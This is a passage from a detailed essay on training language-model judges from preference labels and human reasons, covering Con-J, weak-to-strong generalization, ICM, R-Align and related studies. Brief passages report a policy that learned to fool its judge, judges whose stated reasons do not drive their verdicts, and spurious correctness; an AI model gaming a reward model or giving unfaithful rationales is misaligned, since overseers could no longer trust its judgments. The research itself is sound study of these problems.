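Con-J used between 50,000 and 120,000 labels per subject. If the labels only had to pick out one standard of judgment that the model already had, far fewer should be enough. At one bit per label, 20 perfectly chosen labels could identify one standard among a million. If one label in ten were wrong, it would take about 38. Real labels are much less well chosen, but the gap between 38 and 50,000 is still very large.

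Developers may also use more labels than they need, so the total doesn't prove much. Ye and colleagues describe a small but more informative experiment in their appendix, in which they trained two judges on 3,181 mathematics examples each to see whether better rationales help. The judges reached 67.6% and 64.3% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for the untrained model and 85.0% for the full method, which used about 64,000 examples. A twentieth of the examples produced at most a fifth of the gain, which looks more like teaching the model something new than drawing out what it already knows. However, the researchers trained in batches of 24 with a low learning rate, so one pass through 3,181 examples updates the model only about 130 times, by small amounts. More passes through the same examples might have raised accuracy.

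The evidence from the untrained model's samples is also hard to interpret, because correct verdicts can occur by chance. The version of Con-J without hints learned only from judgments that the model had written unaided. It achieved 41% of the full method's gain on creative writing, 65% on mathematics and 77% on code, so the samples must have included correct verdicts. With only two possible verdicts, however, random guessing would produce at least one correct verdict in eight attempts 99.6% of the time.

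A good rationale is much harder to produce by luck. If one of the eight samples for the prism problem pointed out that 96 divided by 16 is 6, the model could evidently find the error. Ye and colleagues don't report how often the untrained model produced a rationale like that.

The labels could teach the model something new even if it wrote every judgment it learned from. Suppose it chooses between headlines at random and defends each choice with a stock phrase. If the annotators prefer short headlines, training will favor the judgments in which the model chose the shorter one, and the model will learn the annotators' preference.

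The hinted judgments are even weaker evidence of what the model knew, because the hint told the model which verdict to defend, right or wrong. They show that it can argue for a verdict it is given. If the model's reply wasn't in the required format, the researchers asked for the rationale alone and put it into a template with the verdict already filled in.

Con-J's published results don't include a run that trained on one subject and tested on another. The public version improved on preference datasets it hadn't trained on, from 59.0% to 81.0% on Infinity-Preference and from 64.5% to 73.0% on UltraFeedback. But these tests also involve choosing between two chatbot answers, so a newly taught skill would carry over to them. Training on mathematics labels and testing on code would be more informative.

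The best evidence that preference labels draw out what the model already knows comes from an experiment with biased data. The researchers rewrote some of the mathematics training pairs so that the preferred answer was always the more conversational one, then tested on pairs with the opposite pattern. When a third of the training data was biased, the untrained model was right on 85.6% of the pairs where Con-J did better than the scalar reward model, but on only 49.8% of the pairs where Con-J did worse. Much of Con-J's resistance to the bias therefore seems to come from judgments the model could already make. But Con-J also did better than the untrained model on ordinary test pairs unless most of the training data was biased, so it must have gained something from the labels too.

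### Knowing the facts and knowing what people like

Unlike a preference, the correct height of the prism doesn't depend on who is asked, so a model that can divide can find it without a label. One request in Con-J's creative writing data asks for the title of a paper on rural revitalization. The first answer is "Research on Strategic Pathways for Rural Revitalization from a Multi-Collaborative Perspective", and the second is "Comprehensive Rural Revitalization: Deep Integration of Strategies and Practices". The label favors the second, but a model might not be able to predict that even with complete knowledge of rural policy.

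GPT-4o is much more capable than Con-J's untrained base model, yet it scored only two points higher on creative writing, compared with 11 on mathematics. Its greater general ability evidently did little to help it predict what these annotators liked. This suggests that many of the creative writing labels taught Con-J something new, which probably explains much of its far higher score on creative writing.

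Preference labels on mathematics questions can also reflect something other than which answer is correct. One of the paper's examples asks for the date 30 days before August 12, 2021. Answer 1 correctly gives July 13, and Answer 2 gives July 12. Con-J chose Answer 1, but the paper counts this as a mistake because the label favors Answer 2. Training on such a label pushes the model away from a correct answer it can already identify. A higher score then means closer agreement with the annotators, not necessarily better judgment.

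### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't name

Preference labels can draw out a model's knowledge only if the model knows things that its outputs don't show. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a 2022 paper from OpenAI, looked for such knowledge by comparing how well models generate, discriminate and critique answers. For the sum 505,579 + 900,050, generating means computing 1,405,629. Discriminating means saying whether a proposed answer, such as 1,505,629, contains a mistake. Critiquing means identifying the wrong digit and correcting it to 4. The paper calls the differences in a model's performance on these tasks generator-discriminator-critique gaps.

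Most of the experiments used summaries of one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom but leaves out that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft. The researchers asked the model whether a summary had a flaw and calculated

flaw score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. A model could score this summary as probably flawed but fail to mention Minecraft when asked for a critique. The researchers trained a single model on all the tasks so that a gap between its scores and its critiques wouldn't simply reflect a difference in knowledge between two models.

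Larger models generally wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers found no clear trend of critiques catching up with discrimination. They take this to mean that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't put into words. The evidence is fairly weak, since it rests on the absence of a trend in models from before ChatGPT. A model can also learn that certain kinds of summaries are often flawed without knowing what is wrong with a particular one.

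If the researchers are right, though, preference labels seem well suited to bringing out this kind of knowledge, because they act on the verdict, and reaching a verdict is a form of discrimination. The rationale may improve less.

### Can a student know more than its teacher?

In 2023 Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether labels can bring out more than the labeler knows, an effect they named weak-to-strong generalization. A small model took the place of the human annotators. The researchers trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured the result as the performance gap recovered:

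PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

Suppose the weak model is 60% accurate, and the strong model reaches 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and 80% when trained on correct ones. The strong model has then recovered 15 of the 20 points between 60% and 80%, so the PGR is 75%. A PGR of 0 would mean the strong model did no better than the weak one.

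The strong models consistently did better than the weak models that had labeled their data. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained with labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 when the training also rewarded it for confidence in its own predictions. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the closest of the study's tasks to Con-J's.

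The strong model's advantage most obviously comes from its earlier training, but it can also come from filtering out random mistakes in its labels, as the chess models did with the blunders of weak players. This filtering can make a model more accurate than its labels, so a positive PGR is not always a sign of latent knowledge. But according to Canavan and colleagues, later research found that imitating erroneous human answers can leave a model worse than before.

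### Training without human labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used no human labels in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a set of examples and searches for labels that fit together. Apart from what the researchers put into the task description and a few logical rules, any improvement must come from the model.

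One of their illustrations has four claims. One says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another says the reverse. The other two make the same kind of comparison between cheating on software tests and writing correct code. ICM gives every possible set of true-or-false labels a score:

U = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions,

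where α is usually 50. Labels that favor both honesty and correct code predict each other well, because they reflect a single idea of harmlessness. If the model gives each of them a probability of 90%, the score is 50 × 4 × ln(0.9), or about −21. If a less coherent set gets only 60% for each label, the score is about −102.

The labels might be even more predictable if all four claims were called true. If each label had a 95% probability, the first part of the score would be about −10. The formula counts each of the two contradictions twice, which subtracts only 4, so this contradictory set would still score highest, at −14. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so their program also repairs them directly.

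There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all. The search usually starts with eight randomly labeled examples and then repeats these steps:

1. The program picks an example, which may already have a label.
2. The model gives it the label that seems most likely in view of the other labels.
3. The program repairs any contradictions, choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
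4. If the score has risen, the program keeps the change. If it has fallen by d, the program keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks over time.

The search has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5 at the beginning, but only about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. Keeping such changes early on lets it move away from a bad start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately.

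The last stage is to fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced. Wen and colleagues compared the results with training on labels from outside:

| Task | Pretrained model, prompted | Trained on its own labels | Trained on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem correct? (GSM8K) | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this claim true? (TruthfulQA) | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which chatbot answer is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 50 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

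For the first two tasks, the outside labels are the benchmark's correct answers, and for Alpaca they are one person's preference for each pair. The researchers thought the results looked too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment after deleting the correct labels from the files, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code. They couldn't check whether the Llama models had seen the benchmarks during pretraining.

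The Alpaca result complicates the distinction between facts and preferences. The answer that counted as correct was the majority choice of four people, and training on the model's own labels produced better predictions of that choice than training on one person's labels. Preferences that most people share probably appear often enough in pretraining text for a model to learn them.

In another test, the researchers replaced the model's labels with equally accurate ones whose mistakes were random, and the results were considerably worse. They suspect the model's own labels work better because they fit its existing idea of what is correct. The difference would be hard to explain if the labels helped only by adding new information.

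They also had the model guess which of two blog posts a man had written, a task on which models outperform people. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. The model reached 79.7% with its own labels and 80.5% with correct ones. With people as the weak labelers, the PGR formula gives 96% of the gap recovered. Examples labeled by people didn't bring out the same ability, and those labels were only 53.8% accurate, barely better than guessing.

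Wen and colleagues trained a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 pairs that Claude had labeled itself, then used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant scored as well as one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. But the scores came from another Anthropic reward model, which may share some of Claude's preferences.

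### Where a model's own labels fail

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make the method fail. They imagined a user who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs in which only the preferred poem contained the word "sun". They asked the model only which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing. A few human labels could have revealed the pattern.

Human labels also helped with some of the hardest ordinary comparisons. On two difficult parts of RewardBench, most reward models scored close to chance, including those trained on a model's own labels, but the one trained from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Across the whole benchmark, self-labeling worked better for this model than 512 human labels but worse than 5,000. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what the model already knows, and expect the balance between self-labeling and human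 labels to change as models improve.

A deeper problem is that coherent labels can be false. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why coherence works as well as it does. In this theory, coherent labels are those the pretrained model can describe briefly, so searching for them favors simple explanations, which protects against overfitting. But a model can also describe a prejudice or a popular misconception briefly.

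Canavan and colleagues tested this with statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labeled for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was true, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. In a test with math problems, they picked one of the two solutions at random and added a note that a character agreed with it. This lowered most methods' accuracy by over 10 percentage points, much more than adding extra punctuation did.

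The methods were also overconfident. Given a mixture of math solutions and political value judgments, they were about as confident about the value judgments, which have no correct answer, as about the math. If the same happens with preferences, a judge that learns from its own labels might be as confident choosing between two equally good poems as between a right and a wrong height for the prism.

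Canavan and colleagues used probes and a simpler relative of ICM, in which the model's labels from one round serve as examples in the prompt for the next. They didn't test ICM or any other method that fine-tunes the model. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, had compared simple methods of this kind with training on correct labels. According to Canavan and colleagues, the simpler relative produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute, so ICM may well share its weaknesses.

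In the PolitiFact case, the model seems to have some grasp of both accuracy and political leaning, and the difficulty is drawing out the right one. Human labels could do that without teaching the model anything about politics, and few should be needed. This is probably the strongest version of Ye and colleagues' claim. People would also need labels to check the result, because the method itself gives no sign when it has found the wrong concept.

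### What share of the improvement is elicitation?

A rough estimate comes from comparing what a model gains from its own labels with what it gains from outside labels:

elicited share = (accuracy with own labels − accuracy before) / (accuracy with outside labels − accuracy before).

For Wen and colleagues' tasks, this share is about 96% for math solutions, 97% for true claims and 116% for chatbot answers, where the model's own labels worked better than people's. The share is about zero for the poems about the sun, so it depends heavily on what the labels are about.

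Con-J's share is probably lower than the first three figures. Wen and colleagues began with pretrained models that did little better than guess when prompted, so part of the gain may have come from learning what the task was. Con-J began with a chat model that had already learned to follow instructions, and that earlier training had probably drawn out whatever was easy to elicit before training on preference labels began.

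On creative writing, most of Con-J's 18.8-point gain looks like teaching, since neither the untrained model nor GPT-4o did much better than chance. Its 21.6-point gain on mathematics is harder to classify. The problems are at school level and a chat model can solve many of them, so the model probably already had much of the necessary knowledge. But a few thousand examples brought little improvement, and some labels record annotators' mistakes. Running ICM on the same mathematics pairs with the same seven-billion-parameter model would give a direct estimate of how much was elicited. If the model came close to 85% without human labels, Con-J's gain on mathematics would count as drawing out what the model already knew.

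## Does a correct verdict come with correct reasons?

In one of Con-J's test questions, soldiers have five days to set up a 2,000-meter line. They average 350 meters a day for the first three days, and the problem is to find how many meters a day they need over the last two. Answer 2 correctly gives 475, while Answer 1 gives 700 because of an arithmetic mistake. Con-J chose Answer 2, but its rationale described Answer 1 as "straightforward and accurate" and never mentioned the mistake.

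Training on preference labels checks only the verdict, so it would count this judgment as fully correct. But nobody could use its rationale to check the judge, and the main argument for written judgments was that people could do this. A judge that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason may choose wrongly when that reason favors the worse answer. If the judge favors bullet points, for example, a policy can earn higher rewards just by adding them.

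### How good are Con-J's rationales?

Ye and colleagues asked six graduate students to rate rationales for 100 mathematics questions. Each question came with one judgment from Con-J and one from the untrained model, and three students rated each pair. They scored correctness from 1 to 5 and consistency from 1 to 3. A consistency score of 3 means the rationale favors the same answer as the verdict, 2 means it doesn't clearly favor either answer, and 1 means it favors the other answer.

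| | Untrained model | Con-J |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (out of 5) | 2.95 | 3.47 |
| Consistency (out of 3) | 2.91 | 2.87 |

The rationales became more correct even though nobody checked the reasons during training. That is encouraging, but 3.47 is only about halfway between "partially correct" and "mostly correct".

The drop in consistency is small and could easily be chance. If every inconsistent rationale scored 2, about 13 of Con-J's 100 rationales failed to favor either answer, compared with 9 of the untrained model's. But when GPT-4o rated rationales from six versions of Con-J, trained on between 2,000 and 64,000 examples, correctness again rose and consistency fell as accuracy improved. Ye and colleagues suspect that the labels improve the model's choices more than its reasoning.

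GPT-4o was not a very reliable rater, though. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the students' agreement with each other about correctness was 0.79, while GPT-4o's agreement with them was 0.44, and only 0.13 on questions where GPT-4o chose the wrong answer. Some of the students discussed the disagreements afterwards and thought that GPT-4o overrated rationales that favored the right answer for a wrong reason, which are the ones a rater most needs to catch.

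A vague rationale was a sign that the verdict was less likely to be right. When GPT-4o gave a rationale a consistency score of 1 or 2, Con-J's verdict was right only 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% overall. A developer could send those cases to a person to check.

### Does the judge need a rationale at all?

Ye and colleagues also trained the verdict-only version of Con-J on creative writing and code. It scored 72.6% on creative writing and 71.0% on code, slightly above the 72.4% and 70.1% of the version that writes rationales. As on mathematics, the differences were not significant, so the rationales did little to improve average accuracy.

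They did make a difference when the training data was biased. In one experiment, the researchers added a restatement to the end of every preferred answer in the mathematics training data, so that a judge could match the labels by choosing the longer answer. They then tested both versions on ordinary pairs:

| Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Preferred answer is longer | Preferred answer is not longer |
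|---|---|---|
| Con-J with rationales | 68.0 | 58.7 |
| Con-J without rationales | 83.0 | 47.1 |

The version without rationales relied heavily on length, much more than the version with rationales did, although the two were about equally accurate across all the pairs. Ye and colleagues suggest that when a model also has to learn to write rationales, less of the bias goes directly into its verdicts.

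Their small experiment tested whether training on better rationales makes a better judge. GPT-4o rated the rationales of 9,050 judgments whose verdicts it agreed with, and 3,181 (35%) missed full marks for correctness, consistency or both. One judge learned from these 3,181 judgments and another from the same number with full marks, each paired with a judgment that had the wrong verdict. The judge that learned from rationales with full marks was more accurate (67.6% against 64.3%), and its own rationales were slightly more correct (4.25 out of 5 against 4.15).

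This suggests that the quality of the rationales matters, but the two groups also contained different questions. GPT-4o probably gave full marks more often when the difference between the answers was clear, and clear examples may be easier to learn from. A fairer test would train both judges on the same questions, one with good rationales and the other with poor ones.

### Measuring right verdicts with wrong reasons

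*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) calls a correct verdict with a wrong or irrelevant rationale "spurious correctness". In the paper's example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. Answer A sympathizes and offers advice in bullet points. Answer B explains that public speaking anxiety involves a part of the brain called the amygdala, and recommends more practice. A judge correctly prefers Answer A, but only because the bullet points make it easy to scan, whereas the reason given in the reference judgment is its empathy.

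They measure how often this happens as

spurious correctness = correct verdicts whose rationale doesn't match the reference / all correct verdicts.

Another language model determines whether a rationale matches the reference judgment. It picks out the factors that decided the choice in the reference judgment, then checks whether the judge's rationale explicitly identifies them. A vague remark, such as "one answer is more detailed", doesn't count.

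Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B, a model trained as a judge, with Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model. On comparisons from HelpSteer3, the dataset in which annotators also explained their choices, the two were almost equally accurate, at 74.7% and 74.1%. But RRM-32B gave wrong reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts (its rate of spurious correctness), compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. RRM-32B therefore got both the verdict and the reasons right on only 30.6% of the comparisons (0.747 × 0.41), compared with 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

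The researchers then trained one policy with each judge, and both policies earned steadily higher rewards. But on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed while the other kept improving, a difference that the judges' accuracy had not predicted.

The judges also differed in size and training, so their reasons may not explain the collapse. Lai and colleagues therefore compared several judges by the average performance of the policies trained with them. On HelpSteer3, this performance correlated at 0.37 with the judges' accuracy, but at 0.95 with the share of comparisons on which a judge got both the verdict and the reasons right. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because there were few judges and most were versions of the same two Qwen3 models. The judges' accuracies were also all within about three points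 of each other, which makes it hard to predict performance from accuracy.

### What happens when training rewards the reasons

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B as a judge in two ways. One version earned a reward of 1 for every correct verdict, as in J1's verdict-only reinforcement learning. The other earned the reward only if the verdict was correct and the rationale matched the reference. The last column below shows a policy's average score over eight benchmarks after training with each judge. The policy scored 53.9 before training.

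| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Verdict and reasons both right | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Rewarded for the verdict | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Rewarded for verdict and reasons | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the judge slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse, and the policy barely improved. Rewarding the reasons as well improved all three. The smaller Qwen3-8B was a partial exception. Verdict-only training slightly reduced its rate of spurious correctness on HelpSteer3, from 45.8% to 44.6%, while rewarding the reasons as well reduced it to 34.6%. So training on labels alone doesn't always make the reasons worse, but it can't be relied on to improve them.

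### How many of people's reasons does a judge find?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured reasons in more detail. The paper comes from the team at Alibaba that develops the Qwen models. The researchers took 1,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons and had GPT-5 break the annotators' comments into separate points, an average of 4.4 per comparison. Each judge then listed five reasons for its verdict. Another model matched these with the human points and scored each match from 0 to 1. The result is called rationale consistency:

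rationale consistency = average over all comparisons of (total match score / number of human points).

Each reason can match only one human point, so a judge can't get credit for several points with one broad remark. This measure differs from Ye and colleagues' consistency score, which compares a rationale with the judge's own verdict.

In one comparison, a user asked for ads for "Tips" about playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a limit of 100. The annotators preferred Answer B and made four points:

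- Answer A leaves out the name "Tips".
- Answer A uses hashtags, which don't suit an ad.
- Answer A's ads are longer than 100 characters.
- Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both preferred Answer B. o3 found every point except the hashtags, so it scored 3 out of 4. o3-mini found none. It praised Answer B's emoji and heading, which promised ads under 100 characters, but didn't check whether either answer kept to the limit.

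The last human point is a fault in the better answer, so this score measures whether a judge's reasons include the points people raised, even those that count against its verdict. Across all comparisons, o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, though their accuracy was similar. Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training to hide different goals, and nothing in these results suggests that o3-mini was doing so.

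The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4. But a perfect score may be unrealistic because each list combines comments from several annotators. A single annotator would probably miss some of the points too.

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with a reward that multiplied a score for the reasons by 1 for a correct verdict or 0 for an incorrect one. They compared the result with verdict-only training:

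| Rationale consistency | Untrained | Rewarded for the verdict | Rewarded for verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Creative writing, different annotators | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

When training rewarded only correct verdicts, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When training also rewarded the reasons, that share fell below 0.1%. Verdict rewards were nearly identical in both cases, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed that the reasons were getting worse under verdict-only training.

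Judges rewarded for their reasons also gave more accurate verdicts. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, the larger judge scored 82.0%, compared with 75.7% after verdict-only training. This is better evidence than a closer match with people's comments, because it shows that learning people's reasons helped the judge find correct answers. A policy trained with the same judge also scored higher on Arena-Hard's creative writing section (69.1% against 62.0%). That result calls for more caution, because Liu and colleagues' policy had learned to fool the judge on an earlier version of the benchmark.

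Repeated data may also explain part of the rise from 25% to 37%. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 918 of 1,553 validation comparisons in HelpSteer3's preference data were exact copies of training comparisons. If Wang and colleagues' test cases overlap with their training data in the same way, the judge could have memorized some of the human points. That would help explain why it improved so little on creative writing. Repeated data can't explain all of R-Align's results, because its 14-billion-parameter judge also improved on two other benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, where spurious correctness fell from 20.1% to 14.6%.

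### Where do the reference reasons come from?

Both methods need a reference rationale for every training comparison, which brings back much of the writing that preference labels were meant to replace. Wang and colleagues argue that this adds little work, because asking annotators for reasons is already a good way to make them choose carefully. That is true for developers who already collect reasons, but those who collect only choices would have to pay for the extra writing time.

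However, the references are easier to write than demonstrations. A rough list of points is enough, because the judge doesn't imitate its wording. Annotators still have to find the flaws that matter, but they don't have to write a better judgment than the model's.

Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro write the references. For HelpSteer3, it combined the annotators' comments into one judgment. Some other datasets had only labels, so Gemini received the label and had to explain why the preferred answer was better. If it found no important difference, they instructed it to justify the label with minor factors such as tone.

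This is much like Con-J's hints and has a similar weakness, because Gemini has to justify wrong labels as well as right ones. For the mislabeled question about the date 30 days before August 12, Gemini would have to write a reference that justifies the wrong date, and R-Align would reward the judge only for giving the same bad reason.

Gemini-3-Pro, which also graded the rationales in the benchmark, had the lowest rate of spurious correctness of the judges tested, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3. This shows little about the quality of its reasons, because they were compared with references it wrote itself. The 11.7% rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 in its reasoning mode is more informative. It suggests that strong models from different companies often give the same reasons, though they could also share blind spots.

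OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the grader during training, because Gemini would have cost too much. As a judge, gpt-oss-120b had a spurious correctness rate of 37.9%, but its grades on HelpSteer3 rationales agreed fairly well with Gemini's (an F1 score of 84 out of 100). Checking a rationale against a reference seems much easier than writing a good one.

People checked Gemini's grading on only 53 cases, all correct verdicts by Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3. Gemini's grades agreed well with theirs (an F1 score of 90). This is evidence that Gemini can compare two rationales, but it doesn't test whether the references were right.

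### When a judge notices something people missed

A judge whose reasons differ from people's may still be right, because it may notice a real flaw that they overlooked or left out. One of Wang and colleagues' examples comes close to this. A user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. One answer assumes the user means her minister Geoffrey Howe, although she also had a minister named Douglas Hurd.

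GPT-5 gave four reasons against this answer. Three matched the points on the human list, and the fourth was that the answer had overlooked Douglas Hurd. An annotator had commented that the man's first name was Douglas, but the step that turned comments into points dropped this remark because it didn't criticize either answer, so GPT-5's fourth reason had no match.

It still scored 100% for rationale consistency, which only counts how many of the human points a judge finds. But the reward in Wang and colleagues' training also depends on the order of the reasons:

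reward for reasons = sum of precision at each matching reason / number of human points,

where precision is the share of reasons up to that place in the list that match a human point. GPT-5's first, third and fourth reasons matched, so this list would earn

(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.81.

It would earn the full 1 if the remark about Douglas Hurd were left out or came last. The reward therefore lets a judge mention something people missed but discourages putting it first. This does little harm when the extra point is minor. But if people overlooked the one false step in a proof, the judge earns more by starting with something they did notice.

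R-Align can be stricter, because a rationale fails if it omits the deciding factors in the reference, even if its own reasons are valid. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several good reasons can support the same verdict, but they consider this more of a theoretical problem than a practical one because the strongest models rarely fail the check. Their argument is reasonable for comparisons that annotators understand well. It applies less well to the tasks that motivated Con-J, where the model may detect more than the people who supply the labels and reasons.

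### Learning from a sentence or two

Hong and colleagues (September 2026) train on human reasons but do not grade rationales against them. The reasons are the one or two sentences, about 270 characters on average, that HelpSteer3 annotators wrote to explain their preference.

The same model plays two roles. As the student, it sees the request and the two answers and writes a judgment. As the teacher, it also sees the annotator's reason. At each position in the student's judgment, the teacher calculates how likely every possible next token (a word or part of a word) would be. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's:

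loss = average over positions of KL(student's probabilities, teacher's probabilities).

KL divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. Once trained, the judge doesn't need an annotator's reason.

In one example, the student was unsure which criterion to name first when comparing two explanations of code. The annotator had written that one answer "correctly includes" something, and the teacher gave "Correctness" a 97% probability. In another, the student gave "Originality" an 83% probability as a criterion for a story, but the annotator had stressed verifiable details. The teacher spread its probability over several alternatives, including "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

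Hong and colleagues think that the first kind of correction encourages the student to memorize a particular word, while the second helps it learn the idea behind the word. For each position, they calculate

entropy shift = student's entropy − teacher's entropy,

where entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. Their full method ignores the 70% of positions with the highest values, where the annotator's reason did most to make the teacher more certain, and learns from the rest. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the results were:

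| Accuracy | Verdict-only training | Learning from all positions | Learning from the selected 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

The human reasons helped most where a judge has to decide which qualities matter, but verdict-only training was better on mathematics and safety in RewardBench 2. When positions weren't selected, the reasons brought no overall gain, and selecting 30% of positions at random didn't help either.

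The judge trained with this method also did well at choosing between new answers. For each creative writing request, a model wrote eight answers and the judge picked a winner through a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 preferred these winners to a set of reference answers 63.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for winners picked by a judge trained only on verdicts.

This is a promising way to use feedback from people who can't write a better full judgment than the model. They only have to name what decided their choice, and the model works out how to apply it. The method depends on people having a good reason for their choice, and Hong and colleagues warn that it may not help when the feedback is generic or misses the deciding criterion. Their main tests measure only whether verdicts are correct, so it isn't clear that the judges' rationales improved.

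Sun and colleagues try to do without reference reasons. Their method, DECERT, checks whether a rationale is valid and whether it supports the verdict. When several judgments of the same pair reach the correct verdict, it trains the judge to prefer those with better rationales. They report that the trained judge gives more accurate verdicts and better rationales than strong existing judges. But the method still has to determine whether a rationale is valid without a reference, which is easy for "96 divided by 16 is 6" and much harder for a claim that one essay is more original than another.

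### Did the stated reason cause the verdict?

A rationale can be true even if it had nothing to do with how the judge chose. A judge might pick the longer answer out of habit, then find a real flaw in the shorter one. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that, in subjective evaluation, written reasoning often rationalizes a biased decision that it didn't produce.

Con-J shows signs of this. It is about as accurate without a rationale, so it usually doesn't need to write out its reasons to reach its verdict. Even when its rationale didn't clearly support its verdict, the verdict was right somewhat more often than chance, so something other than the stated reasons must have contributed. Its training may also encourage this, because the hinted examples contain rationales the model wrote after being told which verdict to defend.

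Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding a judge for its reasons alone, and the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. A judge can evidently learn to write the reasons people want without using them to reach its verdict.

Still, rewarding reasons along with verdicts must do more than improve the wording. In R-Align's experiments, a policy's reward depended on the judge's verdict and a length limit, not on the rationale. If the policies improved because of the judge's new training, that training must have changed its verdicts. This could happen even if the stated reasons don't produce the verdict, since learning to write about an answer's substance might also change which features affect the judge's choice.

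A more direct test is to change the feature the judge cites. If a judge prefers Answer 1 to the prism problem because Answer 2 contains a calculation error, a developer can correct the 5 to a 6 and ask again. If the preference doesn't weaken, the error probably wasn't what decided it. The same test works for features the judge doesn't mention. A program can remove the bullet points from the sympathetic answer about the failed presentation, and if the verdict changes, the judge wasn't choosing on empathy alone.

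## What does the model learn when people prefer the wrong answer?

Con-J's test questions include the earlier one about the date 30 days before August 12. Con-J correctly chose July 13, but Ye and colleagues count this as a mistake because the human label marks July 12 as the better answer.

The annotator may have subtracted one month instead of 30 days, and the second annotator, who verified the label, may have done the same. Con-J may have chosen the right answer by luck. Its rationale cites the detail and "correct date subtraction logic" of the answer it chose but doesn't mention that July 12 is wrong, and GPT-4o scored the rationale 2 out of 5 for correctness.

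The paper also gives an example of a real mistake by Con-J. A user wanted to reverse a list of planets and put the names in lowercase. Con-J preferred a program that prints two lists, one reversed and one in lowercase, over a program that makes both changes to the same list. This verdict and the one on the date question both differ from the label, so both count as errors when accuracy is calculated. Con-J disagreed with 15% of the mathematics labels, and an unknown share of those disagreements are due to annotators' mistakes.

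### How training would treat the correct judgment

The date question was in the test set, so its wrong label did not affect training. But suppose it had been in the training data, and the untrained model had judged it eight times and chosen July 13, the correct answer, six times. Con-J's program for sorting the judgments uses only the label, so it would count the six correct judgments as negative and the two wrong ones as positive. Training would then make the wrong judgments more likely.

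Without hints, if all eight sampled judgments chose July 13, there would be no positive judgment to pair them with, and they would drop out of training. A hinted judgment in favor of July 12 would count as positive, so the wrong label would enter training even though every sampled judgment chose the right answer.

The DPO loss can then give the wrong label extra weight, because it concentrates on examples where the model doesn't yet favor the positive judgment. Suppose correctly labeled questions teach the model to count days properly. The weight on a typical correct label might then fall from 0.5 to 0.27 (1 − sigmoid(1)), while the weight on the mislabeled date question rises from 0.5 to 0.73 (1 − sigmoid(−1)). The wrong label would then have almost three times the weight of the correct one.

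A single wrong label among 50,000 hardly matters, but many wrong labels matter a great deal if they share a pattern the model can learn.

### Two ways to fit the same labels

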